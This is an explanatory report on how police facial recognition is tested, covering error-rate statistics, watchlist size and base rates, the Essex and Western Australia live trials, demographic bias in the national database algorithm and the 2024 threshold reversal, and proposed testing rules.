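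With no threshold, the right record came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91 per cent. In two of the other three it came second, and in one the software could not extract a template from the selfie. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches, but TPIR fell to 91.9 per cent. About 285 searches that should have found someone returned no correct match, nearly all because the right record ranked first but scored below the threshold.

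The test was easier than an ordinary search, partly because all the volunteers' images date from 2022. A probe and its matching portrait were therefore less than a year apart, while a suspect's custody photograph may be much older. The ISO/IEC standard requires the time between images to be typical of real use, because faces change. In some trials, NIST uses probes from a different calendar year than the stored image.

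The testers also marked the position of the eyes by hand for 28 probes with odd results. This correction is defensible because operators can do the same, and the laboratory disclosed it. It cannot have changed the overall result much, because even if all 28 would otherwise have been misses, the right record would still have come first in 99.1 per cent of searches.

The larger omission is that the laboratory did not test the officer's judgement. The software could return up to 200 candidates per search, and the 99.91 per cent is the share of searches in which it ranked the right face first. The test did not measure how often an officer would have chosen that face, or how often an officer would have picked a wrong one when the person was not in the database.

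### How much a result of zero proves

At a threshold of 0.9, the laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database and got no false matches. The true rate could still be above zero, because a system that averages one false match per 10,000 searches would usually produce none in 3,914.

The "rule of three" gives the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result. If the true FPIR is *p* and the searches are independent, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance drops to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so after *n* clean searches the upper 95 per cent bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. NIST (2015) lists publications on the rule in a presentation on biometric testing, including a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Allright?"

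If the 3,914 searches were independent, the bound would be 3/3,914, or about 0.08 per cent. They were not, because they used nearly ten images of each volunteer. If a volunteer looks like someone in the database, several of the volunteer's images may produce a false match. If not, ten searches without a false match provide little more evidence than one. ISO/IEC therefore treats the number of people as more important than the number of searches. If only the 401 volunteers count as independent, the bound is 3/401, or about 0.75 per cent.

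The truth probably lies between the two, and the laboratory's other figures help to estimate where. At a threshold of 0.8, it measured an FPIR of 2.7 per cent with a standard error (the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one) of 0.5 percentage points. If the 3,914 searches had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.26 points. A standard error of 0.5 points corresponds to roughly 1,050 independent searches. If the same overlap applied at 0.9, the bound would be about 0.29 per cent, but nobody can verify that overlap from a result of zero.

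| What counts as independent | Upper 95% bound on FPIR | False matches this would allow in 10,000 searches for people not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,914 searches | 0.08% | 8 |
| About 1,050 searches, as the spread at 0.8 suggests | 0.29% | 29 |
| Only the 401 people | 0.75% | 75 |

The bound accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the force's searches resemble the test's in both the probes and the database. The laboratory also left the hardest case in the sample, comparisons between a pair of identical twins, out of the false match figures. The software never mistook one twin for the other, but they scored as high against each other as two pictures of the same person usually do. The laboratory was right to report the exclusion, since a reader might otherwise assume that the zero false matches covered twins.

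When a test does produce errors, the ISO/IEC standard has a "rule of 30". A tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90 per cent confident that the true rate is within 30 per cent of the measured one. For example, 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials put the true rate between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory's FPIR of 0.2 per cent represents only about eight false matches. That is fewer than the 11 needed, by the same reasoning, to be 90 per cent confident of the rate to within 50 per cent.

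An agency can use these rules to decide how many people to recruit. Suppose the pass mark is an FPIR of no more than 0.5 per cent, as in the example clause in the previous section. A test with no false positives would need 600 people who are not in the database to show that the software meets this limit, because 3/600 is 0.5 per cent. The British test had 401, so if each person counts as only one independent trial, even its result of zero would not show that the software met the limit. If the limit applies to each demographic group separately, the test needs 600 people in each group. A result of zero in a group of 50 people is compatible with a rate of 6 per cent.

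The example clause therefore needs another sentence, because it does not specify whether the measured rate or the upper bound has to meet the limit. Comparing only the measured rate rewards small tests, which are more likely to turn up no errors by luck. Citing the international standard would not settle the matter either. It requires testers to estimate the uncertainty in their results, but makes it optional to include the estimate in the report. The extra sentence could read:

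> The upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the false positive identification rate must not exceed the limit. The tester must calculate this bound by treating all images of one person as related, and must publish it.

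## What a test score predicts about errors in use

An agency needs more than a test report to predict how many people it will wrongly flag. That number also depends on how many records it searches, how many faces it scans, and how many of those faces belong to people it is looking for. Most alerts could be right at one police force and wrong at another that runs the same software at the same threshold.

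### Larger databases return more wrong people

The false match rate (FMR) applies to a single comparison, so the chance that two different people score below the threshold is 1 − FMR. If a database holds N records and the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them stay below is (1 − FMR)ᴺ. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that at least one does not:

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

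If the FMR is one in a million, a search of 10,000 records for someone who is not among them has about a 1 per cent chance of returning a wrong person. With 180,000 records, the chance is about 16 per cent. With 19 million, roughly the size of the Police National Database, a false match is almost certain, and a search returns 19 on average. To hold the FPIR at 1 per cent in a database that large, the software would need an FMR of about one in 1.9 billion.

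The same reasoning applies to the National Physical Laboratory's results for that database's software, since the real database is about 105 times larger than the one in the test. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 2.7 per cent, so a search for someone not in the test database had a 0.973 chance of returning no false match. Raising that to the power of 105 gives about 0.06, so about 94 per cent of searches for people who are not in the full database would return a false match. At 0.85, where the laboratory measured an FPIR of 0.2 per cent, the figure would be about 19 per cent.

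While the FPIR is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of records, so ten times the records gives about ten times the FPIR. The National Physical Laboratory used this approximation in its report on Corsight Apollo 4, the live system that Essex Police uses. The laboratory ran the software against 180,000 images and divided the results by 10 and by 100 to estimate the FPIR for more realistic watchlists.

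Real comparisons are not independent, because some faces resemble many others and some people appear in a database several times. In the Corsight test, at a threshold of 45, all 48 false alerts came from 27 of the 401 volunteers. When false matches cluster like this, the formula overstates the share of searches that return one. Suppose an average FMR of one in a million comes entirely from a tenth of the population, whose own rate is one in 100,000. A search of 180,000 records would then return a false match for about 8 per cent of people, rather than the 16 per cent the formula gives. But people in that tenth would face a risk of more than 80 per cent, and could set off an alert nearly every time they passed a camera.

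Some suppliers' software lowers scores as the database grows, so that a fixed threshold keeps the FPIR roughly level. This also lowers the scores of correct matches, so the system misses more of them. A buyer of such a product should not apply the formula to it, and should instead ask for results at two or three database sizes.

A larger database also makes correct identifications less likely, because it has more lookalikes who can outrank the right person. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) fits a two-parameter model to results from small populations and uses it to predict how often a technique will pick out the right person in a larger one. The forecast is useful when a full-size test is impractical, but it doesn't replace a separate estimate of false matches.

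### Most passers-by are not on the list

The laboratory reports that Corsight Apollo 4, at a threshold of 55, has a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89 per cent and, for a watchlist of 18,000 images, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.017 per cent. If 100,000 people walk past the camera, about 17 will set off a false alert. The number of correct alerts depends on how many of the 100,000 are on the watchlist.

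| People on the watchlist among 100,000 passers-by | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 17 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 17 | 34% |
| 100 | 89 | 17 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 890 | 17 | 98% |

If a share *b* of the people scanned are on the list, the share of alerts that are correct is (TPIR × *b*) / (TPIR × *b* + FPIR × (1 − *b*)).

British police guidance suggests that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) should stay below 1 in 1,000 in most live deployments. At that limit, a system would produce about 100 false alerts from 100,000 passers-by. If the crowd included ten wanted people and the system had a true positive identification rate of 89 per cent, it would also produce about nine correct alerts, so more than nine in ten alerts would be wrong. A limit on the FPIR therefore limits the average passer-by's risk of a false alert, but it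 does not guarantee that an officer who receives an alert has good reason to believe it.

A shorter watchlist raises the share of correct alerts only if the force keeps the people who are likely to pass the cameras. Cutting the list from 18,000 images to 1,800 reduces the expected false alerts from 17 to fewer than two. If the ten wanted people who will walk past are still on the list, about 84 per cent of alerts will be correct. If the force cuts names at random, probably only one of the ten will remain, and the share will stay at about a third. Essex Police says that for less serious offences it usually limits the list to the town or city where the cameras are, which should remove many people who are unlikely to pass them.

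### Errors per scan and errors per alert

Police in Western Australia ran a trial of live facial recognition from June to October 2026. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* gives interim figures of more than 905,000 faces scanned, 209 alerts and eight incorrect alerts. The published error rate of 0.0009 per cent is the share of scans that produced an incorrect alert, but 3.8 per cent of the alerts were incorrect.

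Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives final figures of 1,380,882 faces scanned and 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force again divides the errors by scans and reports a rate of 0.00065 per cent, "reflecting a high level of system accuracy". Dividing by alerts instead gives 3.1 per cent. The 0.00065 per cent figure matters to a shopper worried about being wrongly flagged, and the 3.1 per cent figure to an officer deciding how much to trust an alert. Neither percentage measures how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert, so the force cannot calculate a TPIR from these numbers.

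Averages over a whole trial also hide differences between places. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, or one per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,700 over the whole trial. The force doesn't break down the incorrect alerts by location. If they occurred at the same rate per face everywhere, one or two of the 15 alerts, or around 10 per cent, would have been wrong.

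*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that University of Essex researchers observed six Metropolitan Police trials in London and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct. The force disputed the findings. An 81 per cent error rate per match can coexist with a tiny error rate per face scanned if the cameras scan a large crowd with few wanted people in it.

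Essex Police has published figures that mix up watchlist sizes. Its website equates a false alert likelihood of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2 per cent is one in 500. The laboratory measured an FPIR of 0.17 per cent with a watchlist of 180,000 images, and one in 57,000 is its estimate for a watchlist of 1,800. The force also reports four false alerts across 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces", while an earlier transparency report, covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, counted 383,356 match attempts in the first 38 deployments alone. If a match attempt is not the same as a face, the force needs to define both before anyone can calculate an error rate from the four false alerts.

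The estimate of one in 57,000 is uncertain even when the list size is right, because it comes from seven false alerts, set off by three people, in just under 4,000 walks past the cameras. The standard error is about three-quarters of the rate, and dividing the rate by 100 to allow for a shorter list leaves that proportion unchanged.

Small trials have the same weakness. In November 2025 the Home Office tried live facial recognition at the port of Holyhead and counted no incorrect alerts among about 7,500 faces, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 2,500. The result supports the trial's target of one in 1,000, but the trial was too small to show that the rate is below one in 2,500.

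### Two evaluations of the Essex system

Essex Police commissioned studies of its live facial recognition system from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory, which delivered its results three months after Cambridge. At the threshold of 55 that the force was using, the Cambridge researchers found a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 50.7 per cent, while the laboratory found 89 per cent (Biometric Update, *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*).

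| | National Physical Laboratory | University of Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 401 volunteers, about ten walks each | 188 actors |
| Place | Video recorded in London and Cardiff in summer 2022 | Cameras on police vans deployed in Chelmsford in 2025 |
| How the software ran | Offline, on the recorded video | Live, on the force's own equipment |
| TPIR at a threshold of 55 | 89% | 50.7% |
| False matches | Seven alerts, from three people, with 180,000 images | Six people misidentified |

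The laboratory's test also used footage from real streets. Its volunteers walked down Oxford Street and through Piccadilly Circus among real crowds, past cameras that police were using that day, and the laboratory then replayed the video through the Corsight software. Its result therefore describes how the algorithm performed on other forces' cameras, while the Cambridge result describes the whole installation in Essex.

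Neither chance nor the threshold can explain a gap of 38 percentage points. If each of the 188 actors counts as one trial, the Cambridge figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, or about 10 if only half of them were on the watchlist. Even at a threshold of 63, a much stricter setting, the laboratory's TPIR was 83 per cent.

The laboratory tested under favourable conditions. Its watchlist photographs of the volunteers were custody-style portraits taken on the same day as the walks, without glasses or masks. Every day of filming was bright and sunny. The organisers asked people to walk normally but not to look down at a phone while approaching the camera, an instruction a wanted person would not have received. Even so, the TPIR ranged from 84 per cent on one day to 93 per cent on another. The rates on two days on Oxford Street, a week apart, differed by almost 7 percentage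 points, perhaps partly because different volunteers attended. A force that tests on a single afternoon could easily get an unusually high or low rate.

Camera position, lighting and software version may account for the rest, but nobody has shown how much each contributed. Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent advisory body, suggested that the force bring both teams together to work out why they disagreed. Until someone explains the disagreement, the lower figure is safer for planning in Essex because it comes from the force's own equipment. If ten wanted people are in the crowd, the force should expect to find about five of them rather than nine.

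### The pause and the choice of threshold

Essex Police paused its live deployments after receiving the Cambridge study, which had found that the system identified Black participants more often than others. The last deployment before the pause was in August 2025. The public learned of the decision in March 2026 from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO says that the force had identified "potential accuracy and bias risks" and calls on all forces to test routinely for bias.

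The force had already had trouble applying test results from another product. In its impact assessment, it promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", Biometric Update reports. That number came from the laboratory's earlier test of a rival product, NEC NeoFace, published in Mansfield (2023), *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The force actually used a setting of 55, on Corsight's own scale.

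The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, helped Essex Police interpret both studies, and the force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) summarises his advice. He saw no support for a threshold above 55, because the force would miss more offenders, and advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need. He said the force could use 51, but doubted that finding 1.7 per cent more people was worth a 0.23 per cent rise in false alarms.

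That comparison does not account for database size. The 0.23 is consistent with the laboratory's results for 180,000 images, a list about 80 times as long as the ones Essex uses. On a list of about 2,200 images, the rise would be roughly 0.003 percentage points, or three more false alerts per 100,000 faces. Some forces would accept that to find another one or two of every hundred wanted people who pass. There is still an argument for 55, because the laboratory found significant differences in false alerts between demographic groups at 50 and below. But the force should base that argument on error rates for its own watchlist.

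Deployments resumed in April 2026 at the old threshold of 55. By June the force's website listed 16 deployments in which the cameras had scanned about 281,000 faces and produced 145 alerts, none of them false. The laboratory's estimate, adjusted for the length of the lists, would have predicted about six false alerts. The system may be better than the test suggested, given that the estimate rests on so few people and that the force and its supplier have since made changes.

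The way the force classifies alerts may also contribute. It counts an alert as false only if an operator or officer determines that the person is not the one on the watchlist. Of the 145 alerts, 118 led to "positive interventions" and 27 did not. An operator may have confirmed some of those 27 from the pictures alone. But if someone disappeared into the crowd before anyone could check, the alert would still count as correct. A separate category for unresolved alerts would fix this.

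### Image quality and software updates

Before the pause, Essex Police traced its false alerts to poor photographs on its own watchlist. A blurred or tiny reference image gives the software little detail for telling one person from another, so a stranger can score above the threshold. The force worked with its supplier to block such images, and its procedure now requires a face to be at least 100 pixels in size for the software to accept it (Essex Police, 2026).

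The force says the errors came from the images "rather than failures of the live matching process itself". The distinction helps an engineer decide what to repair, but the system still identified the wrong person. The laboratory could hardly have found this fault, because it tested with custody photographs. The repair also means that if the only picture of a missing teenager is too small, the software will reject it and the cameras cannot find her. The TPIR won't include this as a missed match, because she was never on the list.

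Retrospective searches often start from worse images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives an error rate of about one in 1,000 in controlled settings, depending on conditions, and describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure. It cites the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom police arrested after the software matched him to a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. An agency can reduce this risk by setting a minimum quality for probe images and testing the software on images just above that minimum. It shouldn't rely on reviewers to catch the errors that poor images cause, since people also find such images hard to judge.

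Software updates can also make a test score out of date. Essex Police says that its supplier has made changes to reduce the disparity and is working on more. The force believes an update has corrected the problem, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. That may be true, but the force's account gives no version numbers for these changes, so a reader can't tell whether either study describes the software now in the vans. The force's equality assessment, Essex Police (2026), also lists older evidence, including NIST results from July 2022 that the supplier provided during procurement. The ethics committee recommended a plan for regular testing. The simplest plan would be to replay the same recorded video through each new release before the force installs it.

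### What only an operational test can measure

It takes a test with the agency's own cameras, records and staff to establish:

- how often the system finds people who are known to be on the list, including those whose faces the camera never captures because of a hat, a tall neighbour or a phone;
- how much that rate changes between sites, seasons and times of day;
- how many wanted people actually pass, which determines the share of alerts that are correct;
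- how many records the software rejects because the photograph is too poor;
- how many alerts turn out to be right, wrong or impossible to resolve;
- what reviewers do with the alerts, and whether officers then stop the right person. One of the 16 Essex deployments recorded an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert.

For the first two, the agency needs volunteers whose passes it logs, for example with the radio tags that ISO/IEC suggests.

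Such a test also scans members of the public who never agreed to take part. Yeung's *From wild west to responsible AI testing in the wild* examines police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice and warns that street tests can themselves cause harm and interfere with people's rights. An agency can limit the risk by recording video during a deployment it would have carried out anyway and later searching the footage against a test watchlist of volunteers and stored photographs. A false match in that search counts as an error, but no officer stops anyone because of it.

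## Unequal error rates and what happens when a test finds them

An average error rate can hide a group that bears most of the errors. The National Physical Laboratory found such a group when it tested the Cognitec software used with the Police National Database. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 2.7 per cent overall, but 0.04 per cent for White volunteers, 4.0 per cent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 per cent for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, it was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women. British police chiefs learned of the bias in autumn 2024 and raised the threshold. Within weeks they lowered it again, because forces were getting fewer leads.

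### Earlier findings

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how accurately three commercial products classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The products misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The study did not measure false matches, because the products were not being asked to identify anyone.

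NIST measured error rates across demographic groups in a 2019 report on 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. False match rates in one-to-one comparisons often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training affect these rates. Some one-to-many algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches.

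Large gaps persist in newer software. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports, citing the Federation of American Scientists, that the best system of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That ratio compares two extremes and doesn't show how common false positives are in either group. If the lower rate were one in ten million comparisons, the higher would be about one in 28,000, which could be acceptable at a passport gate but would be too high for a search of 19 million records.

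### Measuring the gap

To look for unequal errors, a tester calculates both error rates for each group at the threshold the agency uses. The National Physical Laboratory did this at five thresholds, four of which appear here.

| Group | People tested | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.90 | Missed matches at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
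| Asian men | 45 | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| White women | 82 | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| White men | 86 | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The tester has to combine ethnicity with sex, because a check on ethnicity alone would have given Black men and Black women the same 5.5 per cent. Age matters too, since at 0.80 the FPIR was 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over.

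Next the tester has to rule out chance, usually by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard error of that difference. If the true rates were equal, a result above about 2 would occur less than one time in 20. Error rates for Black women and Black men differ by 9.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.6, which gives 3.6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Rates for Black and Asian volunteers differ by 1.5 points with a standard error of about 1.9, so the tester cannot tell from this test whether their true rates differ.

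The ratio between groups is much less certain than the difference. Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. But the White women's rate of 0.1 per cent has a standard error as large as the rate, as happens when a single volunteer accounts for all the errors. In that case, one more such volunteer would roughly halve the ratio, and without the first, the ratio would be undefined because the White women's rate would be zero.

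The smaller the gap in error rates, the more people a test needs to detect it. With one search per person, about 80 people in each group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between error rates of 0.4 and 9.9 per cent. The same chance of detecting a gap between rates of 1 and 2 per cent requires about 2,300 people in each group. The laboratory had 45 to 86 people in each group it compared, so even with ten images of each person it could find large gaps but would often miss moderate ones. It tested only 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity and gave no separate rates for them.

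This weakens one of the laboratory's definitions of fairness, under which a system counts as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. A system can meet that definition more easily when the test is small. At 0.85, Black women had an FPIR of 1.2 per cent and most other groups had zero, yet the laboratory judged the variation not significant. At 0.90, the software missed 17 per cent of Black men and 9.9 per cent of Black women, and the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.051, against a limit of 0.05). A better rule would require the tester to show that the gap is small, with the upper confidence bound on the difference below a stated limit, so that a test with too few people would fail.

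Comparing many groups creates the opposite problem of finding gaps that aren't real. Twenty independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. The laboratory did not correct for this. Its main findings on ethnicity would remain statistically significant after a correction, but the overall difference between women and men (p = 0.025) might not.

### Who is harmed by a false match

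In live facial recognition, a false match harms the passer-by, whose face is the probe, so the FPIR for each group of probes measures that group's risk. In a retrospective search, a false match harms someone in the database, so the tester also needs to count how often each group's records appear among the wrong candidates.

Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the probe, so their number depends on whom the police search for as well as on the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. The table gives the result for searches in which the person searched for was not in the database.

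| Group | Share of probes, matched to arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

The threshold makes the shares more lopsided but the errors much rarer, because only 13 per cent of these searches would then return anyone. In 1,000 searches, the number of Black women wrongly returned as the top candidate would fall from about 40 to 12, and the number of White men from about 470 to 38. An agency that looked only at the shares might choose no threshold, which would put more people in every group at risk.

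These figures still don't predict how many people in each group the police will wrongly suspect. The test database held about 30,000 images of each group. If the national database of 19 million images had the same proportions as the arrest figures, it would hold about six times as many images of Black women as the test database, and more than 400 times as many of White men. False matches to White men would then increase far more than the test suggests. Testing on a balanced database isolates the algorithm's contribution to the inequality, but measuring the rest requires a test on the real records.

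### Why the gap vanished at 0.90

In this test, the software returned no false matches for anyone at a threshold of 0.90, so no gap could be measured there. The results at lower thresholds show that pairs of different Black women get high scores more often than pairs of different White men. The test included only 60 Black women, so by the rule of three, their actual false match rate at 0.90 could be up to 5 per cent if each person counts as one trial.

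However, missed matches rose from 1.0 per cent at a threshold of 0.80 to 8.1 per cent at 0.90. The rate also differed by group, at 2.1 per cent for Asian, 8.7 per cent for White and 13.1 per cent for Black volunteers, and these differences were statistically significant. A missed match benefits the suspect and harms different people from a false match, such as the victim of the crime or the family of a dead person whom the police are trying to identify. The system would probably miss more matches in blurred footage from shops and buses.

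### The threshold goes up and comes down

The Home Office had an earlier warning from its own tests in 2022, which found more false positives for women than for men and performance that varied across racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey. The independent laboratory test was commissioned in winter 2023, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec results. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that her department received the initial findings in March 2024 and that ministers first learned of the bias that October.

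Accounts of what the police did next give different dates. Wilding and Boffey, writing for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, used documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. They report that chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that the NPCC then ordered a higher threshold but reversed the decision "the following month". Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* covers a 2026 report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. In that account, the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month.

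The two accounts are consistent if chiefs heard about the bias in September, the NPCC decided on a higher threshold in October, and it announced and reversed the change in November. "The following month" would then mean the month after the decision. Neither account dates the decision to October, so this is only the most likely sequence.

The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. According to the NPCC documents, the change significantly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now produced results of limited benefit. The Home Office argues that a trained user and an investigating officer examine every potential match, which reduces the risk that police investigate the wrong person. The laboratory did not test whether that review removes the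 bias.

The forces had a real concern, since a search that returns nothing cannot help to find an attacker. But the fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't show how many good leads they lost, because searches that returned only wrong people were also counted as having a potential match. If the higher threshold was 0.90 and the police images were as good as the laboratory's, only about 15 in every 100 searches were for someone in the database, and about 41 of the 56 that used to return a result had returned only wrong people. If the police images were much worse, more of the 42 lost results would have contained the right person. The NPCC could have found out by checking a sample of the lost results against solved cases.

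Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He questioned whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He also pointed out that false matches waste police time, so more leads do not necessarily help even the police.

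The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. However, the Home Office summary states that at the police's operational setting, the software returned a match in over 99 per cent of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. It rules out 0.85, where the rate was 97.4 per cent. The summary says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances". CaraComp reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. That share is higher than before the threshold went up, although the two counts may not cover the same systems.

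### Publication after 20 months

The Home Office published the findings on 4 December 2025, about 20 months after it first received them. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of them only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing that we had not previously been told", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

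The delay is partly explained by Jones's account that the early findings were a draft, and that the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication that October. But the NPCC had considered the draft reliable enough to justify changing a national setting in 2024, so the draft was reliable enough to show to a regulator.

The police and crime commissioners who lead on forensics, race equality and data ethics also complained that nobody had shared the findings with the communities affected. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, acknowledge that there is no evidence of harm in any individual case, but call this "more by luck than design". The lack of evidence is weak reassurance. Biometric Update reports that the inspectorate later could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed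 to any wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, warns that forces are not recording how they use the technology, so people could become suspects without any documented reason.

### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office has chosen Idemia's MBSS algorithm for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with a similar method and dataset. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at some settings, the algorithm has high search accuracy and no significant variation between groups. The *Summary* does not give the error rates, thresholds or group sizes, which are in the laboratory's full report.

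A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", but the Home Office summary supports this only at certain settings. Cognitec's software also shows no significant variation in false matches at a setting of 0.85. The choice between the two products therefore depends on how many people Idemia's software finds at a setting that is fair to all groups, and on whether the police keep it at that setting. According to the summary, the police decide on changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", so they could repeat the reversal of 2024.

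The new algorithm was not yet in use nationally in November 2026. The Home Office had planned to test it in operation early in the year, but in August, Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* still described replacing Cognitec's algorithm as a plan, along with extra staff training and new equality assessments. In November, the inspectorate recommended that the Home Office establish the new national system by December 2027. Big Brother Watch objects that police are still using the old algorithm "at biased settings" in the meantime.

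### What a testing rule must add

An independent test in Britain found the fault, but no rule required a particular response, so the body whose members wanted more leads chose the threshold.

The example clause in "What laws and policies require" has the same weakness. On average, Cognitec's software meets the clause's limits at 0.85, but they apply to each group separately, and the FPIR for Black women at that setting is 1.2 per cent, above the 0.5 per cent allowed. At 0.90, the software misses too many people. None of the five thresholds passes, and the clause does not specify what the agency must then do. It could continue like this, again with figures that are only examples:

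> The agency may not search at a threshold below the one that passed. If a test finds that the software exceeds a limit for any group, the agency must tell the regulator within seven days, even if the result is a draft, and publish the result and the threshold in use within 60 days. Until the software passes a new test, the agency must use the strictest threshold tested, and the regulator may suspend searches. The agency must repeat the test every two years and before it changes the software, the threshold, the kind of probe it submits or the make-up of its database.

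A fixed threshold needs some provision for emergencies. According to PoliticsHome, Suffolk Police promises that "where operationally possible" it will keep its live system at or above the threshold it chose after testing, but an authorising officer can justify going lower, for example to look for suspects just after a terrorist attack. This exception is reasonable if it ends after a set number of hours and the force reports each use to the regulator. Without those limits, an officer could use the exception whenever the system returned too few matches.

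Unless police publish the threshold, nobody outside the police can tell which row of a test report applies. Police might object to publishing it, but a suspect can do little with that number.

Suspension is the hardest part to justify, because it would also stop searches for murderers and missing people. Essex Police accepted a similar loss when it paused its live cameras over possible bias. The fallback to the strictest tested threshold is a compromise that keeps the matches most likely to be correct. A force that wants a lower threshold has to show how many correct matches it is losing. In 2024, the NPCC could lower the threshold without publishing that number.

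The retesting triggers are meant to prevent delays like those in this case. The Home Office updated the database's search algorithm in 2021 and found signs of bias in its own tests the next year, but did not commission the independent test until winter 2023. If it had been required to test before each update, it would have had the result before police used the new version.

The government now plans a law, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, promises an independent oversight body with powers to "monitor compliance and enforce standards". Such a body could have prevented the 2024 reversal only if it had received the laboratory's draft findings and had the authority to overrule the police on the threshold.

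## How well human reviewers spot false matches

The Home Office defends its software by saying that trained staff examine every potential match. That protection depends first on how well people can compare strangers' faces from pictures alone. In a 2026 experiment, untrained people rejected between 79 and 91.5 per cent of the false matches, but also a third of the true ones. In an earlier study, passport staff gave the wrong answer for half of the candidate lists they reviewed. Fingerprint examiners rarely accept a false match, except when a search returns an unusually similar print.

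### Why strangers are hard to compare

People can recognise a friend in bad light or after a haircut because they have seen that face many times. A reviewer comparing two photos of unfamiliar faces has to work out whether a difference comes from the camera or ageing, or means the photos show different people. People also tend to judge unfamiliar faces more by the hair, ears and outline than by the eyes, nose and mouth, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025). Hair is a poor guide because people can change it quickly.

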